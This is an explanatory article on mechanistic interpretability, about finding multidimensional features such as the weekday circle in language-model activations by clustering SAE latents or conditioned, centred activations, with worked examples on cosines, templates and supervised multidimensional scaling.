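# Clustering language-model activations directly to find multidimensional features

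## Multidimensional features and the two places to look for them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: breaking a network into simpler parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals. Clustering a language model's internal activations is one way to take the first step. It suits properties that a model represents with several numbers at once, such as the day of the week. The standard tools tend to break these properties into fragments because they look for single directions.

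### Activations, features and superposition

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through a stack of layers. Each token has a vector called the residual stream, and every layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it. This idea goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. In Mistral 7B, an open model with 32 layers, an activation is a list of 4,096 numbers.

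A feature is a property of the input that the model represents in its activations, such as the text being in French or the current word naming a weekday. The simplest hypothesis is that each feature has one direction in activation space, and that the activation extends further along that direction the more strongly the feature is present. But a 4,096-dimensional space contains at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a model of the world's text presumably needs many more features than that.

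Superposition is the proposed explanation for how a model can store far more features than it has dimensions. The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so each feature can have its own direction if a little interference is acceptable. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small networks, which stored more features as the features became rarer. Two features interfere only when both are active. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, rare or unimportant features can therefore be packed together with little harm, while common and important ones tend to get directions with less interference.

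If activations are sums of a few directions from a huge stock, one can try to learn the stock. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that does this. It has a large number of units, or latents. Each latent $j$ computes an activation strength $a_j(x)$ from the activation $x$, which is zero on most tokens, and has one decoder direction $d_j$. The SAE rebuilds the activation as

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j ,$$

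where $b$ is a constant vector. Training lowers the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ and at the same time penalises large activation strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. On an average token fewer than 300 latents were active, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. The rest, $x - \hat{x}$, is the SAE error. Some authors call it the residual, which invites confusion with the residual stream.

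### The weekday circle

The best-known multidimensional feature is the day of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found it in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B by grouping SAE latents. Projected onto the right plane, the weekday part of the activations forms seven clumps at the corners of a heptagon, in calendar order. Mistral 7B has an extra clump for "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday. Its months form a similar circle, with "winter" between December and January.

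Principal component analysis ranks perpendicular directions by how much the data vary along them. The circle tends to appear in the second and third components rather than the top two. The first component is an intensity axis, and tokens with more intensity lie on a wider circle, so the whole figure is closer to a cone than to a flat ring.

Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), pointed out that a cone of this sort is still a linear representation in the sense that matters most. On this account, features are linear if they add to one another and if a stronger presence of the same thing only scales its vector up. Each weekday then corresponds to a ray from the tip of the cone, and changing the meaning changes the angle. The weekday circle does contradict the narrower claim that every feature is one-dimensional, which people had often confused with linearity.

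Mistral 7B also uses the circle to answer questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. When Engels and colleagues overwrote the position on the circle while the model was processing such a question, its predictions shifted towards the answer for the new position. GPT-2 also has the circle but gets only 8 of 49 such questions right, so a clear shape in the activations doesn't guarantee that the model can calculate with it.

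"Circle" may not be the right word. Engels and colleagues saw phrases such as "very early on Tuesday" shift the activation towards the previous day, which suggested that the ring represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted for an event by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size along an early–late direction outside the plane changed it by one to two hours. When a sentence hedges between two days, the activation mostly moves inwards along the spoke of one of them rather than into the gap between them.

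So it is better to picture seven separate states arranged in a circle. They still span a plane, which is enough for a method that looks for planes. But a smooth curve drawn through the seven points is partly the researcher's addition.

### When several dimensions make one feature

Any two features span a plane between them, so the mere presence of a plane shows very little. Something has to distinguish one two-dimensional feature from two one-dimensional ones that a researcher has lumped together. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that satisfy either of these conditions:

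1. The parts are statistically independent, so that the value of one carries no information about the value of the other.
2. The parts never occur together: whenever one is active, the other is at zero.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation does either. Irreducible features of two or more dimensions are the multidimensional features proper.

Their example for the first condition is latitude and longitude. A model may well represent both whenever a place name comes up, and the two would then fill a plane. But latitude and longitude are independent, at least in the idealised case, so they are two separate features. Their example for the second condition is a one-hot code for dog breeds, which gives each breed its own axis. On "poodle", the poodle coordinate is one and all the others are zero. With seven equally common breeds, each axis is at zero for six breeds out of seven, and the code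 splits into seven separate yes-or-no features.

Neither split works for the weekdays. If the seven days sit at the corners of a regular heptagon, a straight line passes through at most two of them. For any pair of perpendicular axes, knowing the first coordinate therefore narrows the day to at most two candidates, and the second coordinate to at most two values, so the coordinates are far from independent. For the same reason, any coordinate, however it is shifted, is zero for at most two of the seven days. Real activations scatter around the corners and don't satisfy either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues also turn the two conditions into graded scores.

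A Gaussian cloud in any number of dimensions is always reducible, because some rotation makes its coordinates independent, so the definition excludes this kind of noise. Engels and colleagues concede that the definition is purely statistical and does not consider what the model does with the feature. Olah suspects that one could probably describe any multidimensional feature as a set of one-dimensional features that parameterise it. He thinks continuity would be some reason to speak of one feature instead, for example if the model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday. The weekdays meet the definition, which does not require continuity, but evidence from Gupta and colleagues suggests that they lack it.

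### The additive model

Superposition carries over to features of several dimensions with little change. The model of an activation is

$$x = \sum_i V_i f_i + \varepsilon .$$

Here $x$ is the activation, a vector of $d$ numbers, and $i$ runs over all the model's features. The matrix $V_i$ has $d$ rows and $d_i$ columns, where $d_i$ is the dimension of feature $i$. Its columns are perpendicular unit vectors that span the feature's subspace, and $f_i$ is a list of $d_i$ numbers that gives the position within that subspace. For the weekday circle, $d_i$ is 2 and $f_i$ is roughly $r(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, where $r$ is the radius and the angle $\theta$ advances by a seventh of a turn per day. (If one includes the axis of the cone, $d_i$ is 3.) When a token has nothing to do with feature $i$, $f_i$ is zero. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is noise, which Engels and colleagues leave out and *Subspace-Aware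 Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) adds. If every $V_i$ has a single column, the formula reduces to the older picture of one direction per feature.

The formula requires that only a few of the $f_i$ are nonzero on any one token and that the subspaces are nearly perpendicular to each other. Engels and colleagues prove that exponentially many such subspaces can still fit, though their lower bound on the number shrinks quickly as the dimension of the features grows.

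To recover the active features, Dalili and Mahdavi assume that fewer than $\frac{1}{2}(1 + 1/\mu)$ are active at once, where $\mu$ is an upper limit on the cosine between a vector in one subspace and a vector in another. With $\mu = 0.1$, that allows five. About 300 latents are active at once in the SAEs of Templeton and colleagues. Latents are not the same thing as features, but for 300 active features $\mu$ would have to be below 0.002, and two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.016. The theory therefore shouldn't be expected to guarantee the results on a real model, though a method can still work well there because guarantees of this type cover the worst case.

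The formula is a working hypothesis. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) use a similar formula, with curved surfaces in place of whole subspaces, and state that they do not claim real networks obey it. There is some direct support for the hypothesis. Gupta and colleagues took web excerpts that ended in a weekday and swapped in each of the other six days. Changing the preceding text mostly moved the points for all seven days together, without changing their arrangement or orientation, as expected if the context contributes separate terms to a sum.

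### Two things to cluster

An SAE represents a plane poorly because each latent has only one direction. Two latents could span the plane (three or more if their strengths cannot be negative), but the penalty on activation strengths leads to tiling, in which more latents are each active on a small part of the feature. In Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi picked out 77 latents by their responses to month names. Someone who inspects these latents one at a time sees only parts of the calendar, not the ring that the months form.

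One way to reassemble a feature that an SAE has split across several latents is the latent route, in which the researcher clusters the SAE's decoder directions, rebuilds the activations from the latents in a single cluster, and examines the resulting shape. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, clustered decoder directions rather than activations because their geometry shows which latents write into similar parts of the residual stream. There are also relatively few directions to cluster. Levinson's SAE for Gemma-2-9B had 16,384.

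The activation route clusters the activations themselves. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) did this on a large scale, fitting as many as 32,000 regions to 100 million activations at a time. Each region had a centre and ten directions of local variation. The paper used whole activations from general text. A more targeted version first narrows down the data and removes the part that an SAE can already account for.

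The latent route clusters SAE decoder directions, each of which belongs to one feature if the SAE has worked as intended. The activation route clusters activations, which are much harder to separate because each is a sum over many features. However, a cluster of latents can only contain what the SAE has learned. Any feature it missed is in the SAE error and can be found only by the activation route.

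Both routes can use subspace clustering. The more familiar k-means algorithm assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats. Subspace clustering, in the version Levinson uses, replaces the centres with low-dimensional subspaces. It assigns each point to the subspace with the smallest perpendicular distance, then tilts each subspace to fit its members better. The resulting groups can be very different from those of k-means. If two sheets of paper cross in the middle of a room, dots at opposite ends of one sheet belong together although they are metres apart, while two dots near the crossing may almost touch and belong to different sheets. Monday and Thursday are like the distant dots, because they belong together but lie on nearly opposite sides of the weekday circle.

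Subspace clustering takes for granted that each point lies near a single subspace. Activations, as sums, do not, and so the targeted version of the activation route prepares them first. It has three steps:

1. Condition. Keep only the activations from chosen tokens, positions or contexts, for example those on the names of weekdays.
2. Subtract. Remove from each activation the part that an SAE already explains.
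3. Cluster. Sort the vectors that remain into groups, each near its own low-dimensional subspace, and treat every group as a candidate for a multidimensional feature.

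## Why a single activation does not lie in a single feature's subspace

Subspace clustering comes from fields such as computer vision, where its main assumption is nearly true. In *Sparse Subspace Clustering*, Elhamifar and Vidal (2012) tested their algorithm on videos of several moving objects. The paths of points tracked on a rigid object lie near a low-dimensional subspace specific to that object. Each point is on only one object, so each path has exactly one correct label, which the algorithm has to recover.

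In the additive model, an activation is a sum of parts from many features, so no label can name a single feature's subspace that contains it. For example, the activation on "Monday" in a French email complaining about a late delivery has a part in the weekday plane, plus parts for French, email, complaints and much else. The sum lies outside all of these features' subspaces. A clustering algorithm will still give the activation a label, so anyone using the clusters has to work out what that label means.

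### Two Mondays in a sum of sixty features

Suppose that 60 features are active on each token. The published GPT-2 SAE that Dalili and Mahdavi use as a baseline has about that many active latents per token, and the one for Mistral 7B has 285. Suppose also that every active feature contributes a vector of length one and that the features active on the same token are perpendicular. The squared length of the activation is then 60. Now take two "Monday" activations from texts that have nothing else in common. Their inner product is 1, all of it from the weekday feature, and their cosine is

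$$\frac{1}{60} \approx 0.017 .$$

Because of superposition, the model's features cannot all be exactly perpendicular, so even unrelated activations can have a nonzero cosine. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096} = 1/64 \approx 0.016$, with either sign. The 59 other features of one activation and the 59 others of the second form 3,481 pairs, and each pair adds a small accidental overlap of this sort. If the overlaps are independent, their total changes the cosine by about $59/(60 \times 64) \approx 0.015$, which is close to the 0.017 from the shared weekday. A threshold low enough to catch half of the Monday pairs would also let through about one in seven unrelated pairs.

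Distances are no more helpful. The two Mondays are 10.86 apart and an unrelated pair is 10.95 apart, a difference of less than 1%. For two different days, the weekday parts can even make the activations less similar. Those of a Monday and a Thursday lower the cosine by 0.015.

Subspace clustering is meant to handle such pairs, but the weekday plane accounts for only a sixtieth of the activation's squared length, so the perpendicular distance from the activation to that plane is 99% of the activation's length. The subspaces of the other 59 features fit equally well, so the algorithm has to break a sixty-way tie when it assigns the activation to the nearest subspace.

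Averaging can still recover the weekday. If someone who knows which tokens are Mondays averages the activations of 1,000 of them from varied contexts, the other features mostly cancel. Their remaining squared length is about 59/1,000, or 0.06, against 1 for the Monday vector. But clustering has to find the group before it can take the average, and the small cosine makes the group hard to find.

Conditioning makes a shared day easier to detect when combined with subtracting the mean activation. Suppose a researcher keeps only weekday tokens from very similar sentences, so that 50 of the 60 features have the same value throughout. Without the subtraction, the shared day becomes harder to detect, because the 50 constant features give every pair a cosine of at least about 0.8 and the shared day adds only 0.017. Subtracting the mean removes the constant features and leaves ten. Two Mondays that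 share only the day then have a cosine of $1/10 = 0.1$, which is about seven times the new standard deviation of accidental overlaps, 0.014.

That calculation assumes a favourable case, in which the 50 features are exactly constant and the other nine vary independently of the day. The seven days must also be about equally common, since otherwise the mean has a component in the weekday plane and subtracting it shifts the weekday circle off centre. Even at a cosine of 0.1, nine tenths of the squared length lies outside the weekday plane. To raise the cosine to 0.5, the researcher would have to remove eight of the nine other features, which is the reason for subtracting what an SAE can explain.

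### When features differ in strength

Real features are not equally strong. If the weekday feature has strength $s_w$ and feature $i$ has strength $s_i$, and the strengths are the same in both activations, the cosine of two activations that share only the day is

$$\frac{s_w^2}{\sum_i s_i^2} .$$

Because the cosine depends on the squares of the feature strengths, a few strong features can outweigh many weak ones. If the weekday feature were three times as strong as each of the other 59, two activations that share only the weekday would have a cosine of 0.13, which is easy to detect without any preparation. At half the strength of the others, it would give 0.004. Now suppose the weekday feature has strength one, as do all the others except one for the language of the text, which has strength ten. Two activations that share only the language have a cosine of 0.63, while two that share only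 the weekday have a cosine of 0.006. Any clustering algorithm will sort these activations by language.

There is some evidence that a few strong components dominate in practice. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) collected activations from six open models, scaled them to length one and ran principal component analysis. In spaces of roughly 5,000 dimensions, 30 components accounted for 40–90% of the variability. The analysis pooled all layers and used only prompts that teach a task by example, and both choices probably make the figure higher than it would be for one layer on general text.

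Shafran and colleagues divided raw activations into regions, and the results were mostly what one would expect if strong shared components determine the grouping. Some regions were narrow and contained a single word, such as "in" or "National", in varying contexts, while others covered a broad theme such as films or emotions. Activations from Gemma-2-2B tended to group by token, whereas most regions in Llama-3.1-8B were thematic, even when there were 32,000 of them.

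### Writing an activation in terms of other activations

Some subspace clustering algorithms avoid distances altogether. That of Elhamifar and Vidal relies on what they call self-expressiveness. It writes each point as a combination of the other points,

$$x_i = \sum_{j \neq i} c_{ij}\, x_j ,$$

and looks for the solution with the fewest nonzero coefficients $c_{ij}$ (in practice, the one with the smallest sum of absolute values). In a two-dimensional subspace, two other points from the same subspace are normally enough. Points from elsewhere would bring in components that further points then have to cancel, so the sparsest solution tends to stay at home. Abdolali and Gillis (2021), in *Beyond Linear Subspace Clustering*, call a solution that does so subspace preserving. The algorithm then links each pair of points with strength $|c_{ij}| + |c_{ji}|$ and cuts the resulting network into clusters.

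With sums, the sparsest solution wanders off. Imagine a tiny dataset with four activations, each the sum of two features: a weekday in French text, a weekday in a contract, a number in a contract and a number in French text. Ignoring the different values that each feature can take, the first activation is exactly

$$(\text{weekday} + \text{contract}) - (\text{number} + \text{contract}) + (\text{number} + \text{French}) .$$

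Subtracting the activation for a number in a contract from that for a weekday in a contract, then adding that for a number in French, gives a weekday in French, because the contract and number features cancel. All three coefficients have the same size, so the algorithm links the French weekday to the number in the contract as strongly as to the other weekday, although the French weekday and the number in the contract have no feature in common.

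Bhalla and colleagues make the general point that the coefficients must include every feature active in the activation, and so cannot be subspace preserving. They conclude that one should cluster the learned directions of an SAE, because no single label fits the whole activation. This is a good argument against clustering raw activations. It is weaker against clustering activations that have first been conditioned and stripped of most other features, since this preparation is meant to produce a dataset in which one label per point is roughly right.

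If the weekday is treated as the signal and everything else as noise, the noise in the example with 60 equal features has 59 times the squared length of the signal. The noise also has subspaces of its own, which an algorithm can find just as well as the weekday's. Elhamifar and Vidal extend their method to noisy data, but Abdolali and Gillis list the noise level among the things that make subspace clustering hard, along with the separation of the subspaces and the number of points in each.

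### What a cluster of raw activations means

An activation lies in a subspace that belongs to a combination of features rather than to a single one. Eldar and Mishali (2008), in *Robust Recovery of Signals From a Structured Union of Subspaces*, consider signals that are sums of parts from $k$ subspaces, chosen from a list of $m$. Each choice of $k$ subspaces spans one larger subspace, and there are $\binom{m}{k}$ choices. For a modest model with 1,000 features, 60 of them active at a time, that is about $10^{97}$ larger subspaces. If each feature is two-dimensional, each larger subspace has 120 dimensions, and identifying it takes at least 120 activations. If features combined at random, no realistic dataset would contain even two activations from the same larger subspace.

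Eldar and Mishali can still recover such signals because they know the $m$ subspaces in advance and only have to work out which are active, whereas clustering has to discover the subspaces too.

Text is repetitive, so some combinations of features occur often, such as those produced by a licence notice at the top of a source file. A cluster of raw activations is likely to be one of these frequent combinations, or several that share their strongest features. The cluster can be interpretable but reveal little about the individual features in it.

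Bhalla and colleagues prove a version of this for methods that describe the data by a set of landmarks, which are typical points that the rest of the data lies between. Suppose that two features are always active, in perpendicular subspaces, and that the part from the second is never shorter than $\delta$. If each landmark is within $\varepsilon$ of a possible activation, it is at least $\delta - \varepsilon$ away from every value that the first feature takes by itself. The landmarks cover combinations of the two features and are not close to either one alone. Averaging a cluster over many contexts can partly avoid this problem, because the second feature may cancel out, but only if the cluster's members are already grouped by the first feature.

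### Regions or sums

This argument depends on activations being sums of many features. Shafran and colleagues argue instead that activations gather in regions of related meaning and vary in only a few directions within each region. An activation then has two parts, the centre of its region and an offset from that centre. On this view, regions are a proper unit of analysis, and it is reasonable to sort activations into them.

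The description's simplicity counts in its favour. Shafran and colleagues judged 96% of the content of their decompositions interpretable, weighted by length, against 29% for SAEs. The comparison isn't quite even, since graduate students judged the offsets by looking at neighbouring examples, while a language model judged the SAE latents from short published descriptions. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, raises a more basic objection. If distance in the space simply reflected difference in meaning, a sentence about blue boats would be close both to sentences about other blue things and to sentences about boats. Clusters would appear because the world contains many similar sentences, but they would be a consequence of how the space is organised rather than the organisation itself. The post applies the same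 warning to SAEs and adds that superposition alone doesn't explain why the weekdays lie in calendar order.

Reconstruction error does not show which of the two pictures is right. In Gemma-2-2B, the finest division into regions had a higher error than an SAE at layer 6 (0.80 against 0.59) and a slightly lower error at layer 18. In Llama-3.1-8B, the regions did slightly worse than the SAE at layer 22 and far better at layer 8, but at layer 8 even plain k-means with 1,000 centres beat the SAE, so that SAE was probably a poor match for the data. Bhalla and colleagues trained a region model of the same type on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, and it explained about 55% of the variance, while the SAEs they kept for their main experiments explained over 85%. However, an SAE can use many more numbers for each activation. Most of Bhalla and colleagues' SAEs used between 64 and 256, while the regions of Shafran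 and colleagues have ten local coordinates.

A better test is whether the same subspace appears in different regions. If activations are sums, the weekday plane should have the same orientation in a recipe as in a contract. If regions are fundamental, each has its own directions, which need not match those of other regions. The context swaps by Gupta and colleagues favour sums for weekdays, but this may not hold for every feature.

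The number of directions in which activations vary is harder to interpret. Dalili and Mahdavi found that, out of 768 dimensions, 14 components explain 90% of the variance of GPT-2's activations on prompts with terms for time, and 33 do on prompts with place names. Local low-dimensional structure could explain these low counts, but so could a sum of many features, if the controlled prompts kept most of them constant. They also divided activations from general web text into 256 clusters and fitted 16 directions to each, which captured 84.0% of the variance of new activations, compared with 74.5% for a single set of 256 directions. This result supports local subspaces, but it doesn't support assigning each activation to a single region, because each reconstruction could combine the subspaces of up to 16 clusters.

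Superposition also predicts that activation space is "spiky". With eight feature directions in three dimensions and two active at a time, activations fill 28 planes through the origin and leave the space between them empty. In a real model, the planes become subspaces of perhaps a hundred dimensions, with somewhat blurred edges. The midpoint between our two Mondays would fall between these subspaces, because it has the weekday at full strength and 118 other features at half strength, nearly twice the usual number. Regions also have gaps between them, so empty space alone is weak evidence for superposition. The two views differ on midpoints between activations in the same region, which should be ordinary activations if regions are fundamental and strange ones if activations are sums of a few features.

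The evidence for the spiky picture is mixed so far. If it were right, a probe that measures one feature's direction should read almost zero on most tokens and a large value on a few. Probes usually give noticeable scores on most tokens, perhaps because they pick up several features at once or because some features are nearly always active. Models also tolerate moderate changes to their activations better than one would expect if most of the surrounding space contained no valid activations, though later layers may be correcting the errors.

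The two pictures probably conflict less than they seem to. Activations that are sums of a few strong parts and many weak ones will look like a set of regions at a coarse scale. The strong parts determine the region, and the weak ones produce the variation inside it. An experiment by Shafran and colleagues on Gemma-2-2B fits this reading. Using only the centres of regions, they could still change which continent the model assigned to a place (86% accuracy), but for the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, accuracy fell from 80% to 39%. The weekday circle could appear either between regions or within them. If regions follow the token, each day gets its own region and the circle appears only in the arrangement of the seven centres. If they follow the topic, the days are scattered over many regions, and the circle is a small part of the variation in each.

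## Step one: choosing which tokens and contexts to include

Clustering can only find a feature that varies across the activations being clustered. Restricting the tokens and contexts holds unwanted features constant, but restricting them too much also holds the wanted feature constant. The researcher also has to know more in advance about what there is to find when the data are narrow.

### From all tokens to one prompt

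Including all tokens requires almost no assumptions, but it lets both the token and its context vary freely. The LessWrong post *unsupervised feature discovery via simple clustering* describes doing this on layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 50,000 documents cut to 512 tokens each. K-means split the activations into 64 groups, then kept splitting those in two until there were 2,048. That is at most 25.6 million activations, or about 12,500 per group on average. If the name of each day of the week makes up 50 of every million tokens, which seems a plausible order of magnitude for web text, all seven days together would supply about 9,000 activations, fewer than one average group. Any feature could turn up in principle, but most of the groups are likely to reflect common and strong features.

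Restricting the data to one token type, such as "Monday" in many contexts, holds the day, the spelling and most of the grammar constant, but much of the activation can still vary. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) reports that in GPT-2 Medium, the token's embedding, the vector that starts the residual stream, has a length of about 3.1. The part added by the layers grows from a length of 6.3 at layer 1 to 9.7 at layer 23, where its squared length is about ten times the embedding's. Not all of this added part varies between contexts, since it includes whatever the layers compute about the word itself.

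*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) gives some idea of what varies among activations on the same token. It describes latents that track position relative to the start of a sentence or paragraph, latents that stay active over a whole chunk of text with a common theme, and latents that favour next tokens with a particular initial letter. Clustering "Monday" activations could find features like these, or perhaps the difference between a past Monday and a future one. It cannot find the weekday circle, because all the activations are at Monday's position on it.

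When the data includes all seven weekday names, the day varies again and the circle can be found. The central trade-off in conditioning is that a single token type removes the variation that forms the circle, while including the whole family requires the researcher to suspect in advance that these seven words belong together. The researcher still doesn't know how they are arranged, which could be in a ring, in a line or as seven unrelated points.

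Listing tokens by hand also decides in advance which ones count as part of the family. A list of the seven day names would have missed the "weekend" clump in Mistral 7B. A list can also bring in unrelated senses of a word, so when Dalili and Mahdavi collected 150 examples of each month name from ordinary text, they kept "May" and "March" only where the context was a date.

Ordinary text leaves a lot of other variation in the activations. Gupta and colleagues projected the activations from their web excerpts onto the plane of the circle. The root-mean-square distance between points and the centre for their day was 0.65 times the circle's radius, and the centres of neighbouring days were 0.90 radii apart. If the scatter is Gaussian and equal in all directions, about three in ten points lie closer to the centre of a wrong day than to their own.

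A template reduces variation from context by repeating one sentence and changing one slot, as in "The class meets on Monday" and "The class meets on Tuesday". These models process text from left to right, so the activation on the day's name can differ only because of the name. But the name's properties vary together, including its place in the week, its spelling and how common it is, and seven words are too few to separate these properties.

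The narrowest choice is a fixed position in a task prompt, such as the 49 weekday questions of Engels and colleagues, which combine seven days with seven durations. Only the day and duration vary at the day's token, while the answer may also vary at the last token. The questions are balanced, so knowing the day, the duration or the answer alone gives no information about either of the others, although any two determine the third. At many layers, the circle appeared in the top two principal components of the day's token, so clustering was unnecessary.

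A plane fitted to such narrow data may not carry over to other settings. Engels and colleagues fitted one circle to the task prompts at layer 8 of Mistral 7B and another within the plane they had found from SAE latents. They then used each circle to overwrite the day and compared the model's scores for the original and new answers. The first circle worked slightly better at layer 8, where it put the new answer ahead by 2.58 on average, compared with 2.01 for the second. When they reused the circles at layer 6, the first left the two answers level, while the second still put the new answer ahead by 2.32.

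### Families without a hypothesis

The LessWrong post *How are activations in a transformer clustered together* proposes forming a family without naming it, by picking any activation and collecting the ones closest to it. But the strongest features dominate these distances, so the neighbours of a "Monday" are likely to be either other Mondays, which gives a family with only one token type, or other words from similar documents. Including the neighbours of those neighbours might add "Tuesday", but it might equally add "morning".

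The model's predictions are a more promising source of word families. After "The meeting is on", a model typically spreads its probability over several weekdays. A researcher could link two words whenever the model gives both more than, say, 5% probability at the same position, and treat each tightly linked set as a family. This should group the weekdays without anyone having to choose them in advance.

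Some evidence suggests that predictions are a natural way to sort activations. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) measured how activations vary across structured sets of prompts and found that, in every model tested, the activations' geometry is organised relative to the model's next-token prediction. But on constrained prompts, the part of the residual stream that feeds the prediction had fewer than 20 effective dimensions out of thousands. Many features may have little to do with the next word, and families based on predictions could easily miss them.

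Keeping only positions where the model is confident of "Monday" again removes the variation between days. An automatic procedure also produces thousands of families, so some will show an attractive shape by chance.

### Centring and averaging

When the data contain several templates, differences between the sentences can obscure the differences between the days. Researchers can correct for this by centring the activations within each carrier sentence (the text around the slot). They fill the slot with every value in turn, average the resulting activations, and subtract this average from each of them.

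Write the activation for sentence $s$ and value $v$ as

$$x_{s,v} = c_s + w_v + r_{s,v} ,$$

where $c_s$ depends only on the sentence, $w_v$ only on the value, and $r_{s,v}$ on the particular combination. Centring removes $c_s$ completely. The following example uses three days, two sentences and activations of only two numbers, with $r_{s,v}$ equal to zero:

| | "The class meets on …" | "He arrived last …" | Average of both |
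|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (12, 4) | (5, −5) | (8.5, −0.5) |
| Wednesday | (9, 6) | (2, −3) | (5.5, 1.5) |
| Friday | (9, 2) | (2, −7) | (5.5, −2.5) |
| Mean of the column | (10, 4) | (3, −5) | (6.5, −0.5) |

In the raw numbers, Monday in the first sentence is 3.6 from Wednesday in the same sentence but 11.4 from Monday in the second sentence, so a clustering algorithm would group the points by sentence. Subtracting each column's mean from its entries gives both sentences the same triangle of points: (2, 0) for Monday, (−1, 2) for Wednesday and (−1, −2) for Friday.

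Averaging by value takes the mean activation for Monday, for Wednesday and so on. In the last column it gives the same triangle, because every day occurs once in every sentence. Natural text isn't balanced this way. If Monday occurred only in the first sentence and Friday only in the second, their averages would be (12, 4) and (2, −7), and most of the distance between them would come from the difference between the sentences. Gupta and colleagues restored the balance by swapping weekdays to make seven versions of each excerpt, which they then centred. Where swaps are impossible, regression can remove the effects of known variables such as position.

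Centring also removes what the days have in common, including most of the axis of the weekday cone, so a cone will look like a flat ring afterwards.

Averaging can also hide the shape itself. Suppose a third sentence rotated the triangle by half a circle, with Monday at (−2, 0), Wednesday at (1, −2) and Friday at (1, 2). Averaged with the centred first sentence, all three days would land on (0, 0), although each sentence forms a triangle. Averages also hide the scatter of individual tokens. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026), which averages activations by value before applying PCA, warns that the averages can lie along a line even when the individual tokens do not. The average for "May" could fall between the activations for the month and those for the verb, where there may be no activations. With few values, the averages also look low-dimensional partly because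 there are so few of them. Seven averages span at most six dimensions after their common mean is subtracted, so the top two components must hold at least a third of the variance.

### PCA on templates

Bhalla and colleagues applied PCA to templates at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, always reading the last token:

| Variable | Template | Prompts | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | "They are … years old." | 99 | line |
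| Temperature | "Today it's … degrees Fahrenheit outside" | 150 | line |
| Day | "It's … on …", with a time and a day | 420 | circle |
| Colour | "The hex code … is for the color" | about 900 | paraboloid |

The paraboloid is a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around the bowl and lightness as another dimension. In every template except the one for days, all prompts end with the same token, so the shape cannot come from that token's embedding. The model must have carried the information forward from the slot.

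To test whether the model uses these shapes, Bhalla and colleagues divided each variable's range into 5 to 10 bins and averaged the activations in each bin. They then shifted the activation of one base prompt in small steps along straight lines from each average to the next, and recorded the model's probabilities for words such as "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "burning". The probabilities changed smoothly and in the expected order.

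This is good evidence that the model uses these directions. The smoothness is less informative, because small steps along a straight line between two activations will often shift probabilities gradually. It also doesn't show that the model produces activations between the averages without intervention, and for weekdays, evidence from Gupta and colleagues suggests that it mostly doesn't.

Dalili and Mahdavi centred the activations for days and months within each carrier sentence at layer 8 of Mistral 7B. Days and months each formed a ring, and moving an activation around its ring changed the model's probabilities for the names of days or months. Ages formed a curve, and moving an activation along it made "senior" more likely relative to "child".

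In both studies, the researchers chose the variable and used templates that removed most other variation, so PCA was enough to find the rings. The discovery therefore depended heavily on how the templates were written. But the rings are useful for checking a clustering method. If PCA on templates has located the weekday plane, a researcher can run the clustering method on broader data and measure how close its result is to that plane.

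### Supervised multidimensional scaling

Someone has to judge by eye whether a PCA plot looks like a circle. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2026) replaces this judgement with a score, which it uses to compare candidate shapes on labelled tokens.

Each token first gets a number $y$. For a calendar date, $y$ runs from 0 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December. A candidate shape is then a rule for how far apart two labels should be. With $\delta = |y_i - y_j|$, the rule for a circle is

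$$d_{ij} = 2\sin\bigl(\pi \min(\delta,\, 1-\delta)\bigr) .$$

Dates half a year apart are at distance 2, and New Year's Eve coincides with New Year's Day. For a line the rule is simply $d_{ij} = \delta$, and for unordered clusters it is 0 for equal labels and 1 otherwise. Classical multidimensional scaling converts the distances into ideal coordinates, and a regression finds the linear map $W$ that takes the activations as close as possible to them. The score, called stress, measures the mismatch on examples that the regression has not seen:

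$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \bigl(\lVert W(x_i - x_j)\rVert - d_{ij}\bigr)^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2} .$$

A perfect fit has a stress of zero. Testing on unseen examples is essential because Tiblias and colleagues use at most 500 activations, each with up to several thousand numbers, and a regression with so many inputs and so few examples can fit almost any shape to its training data.

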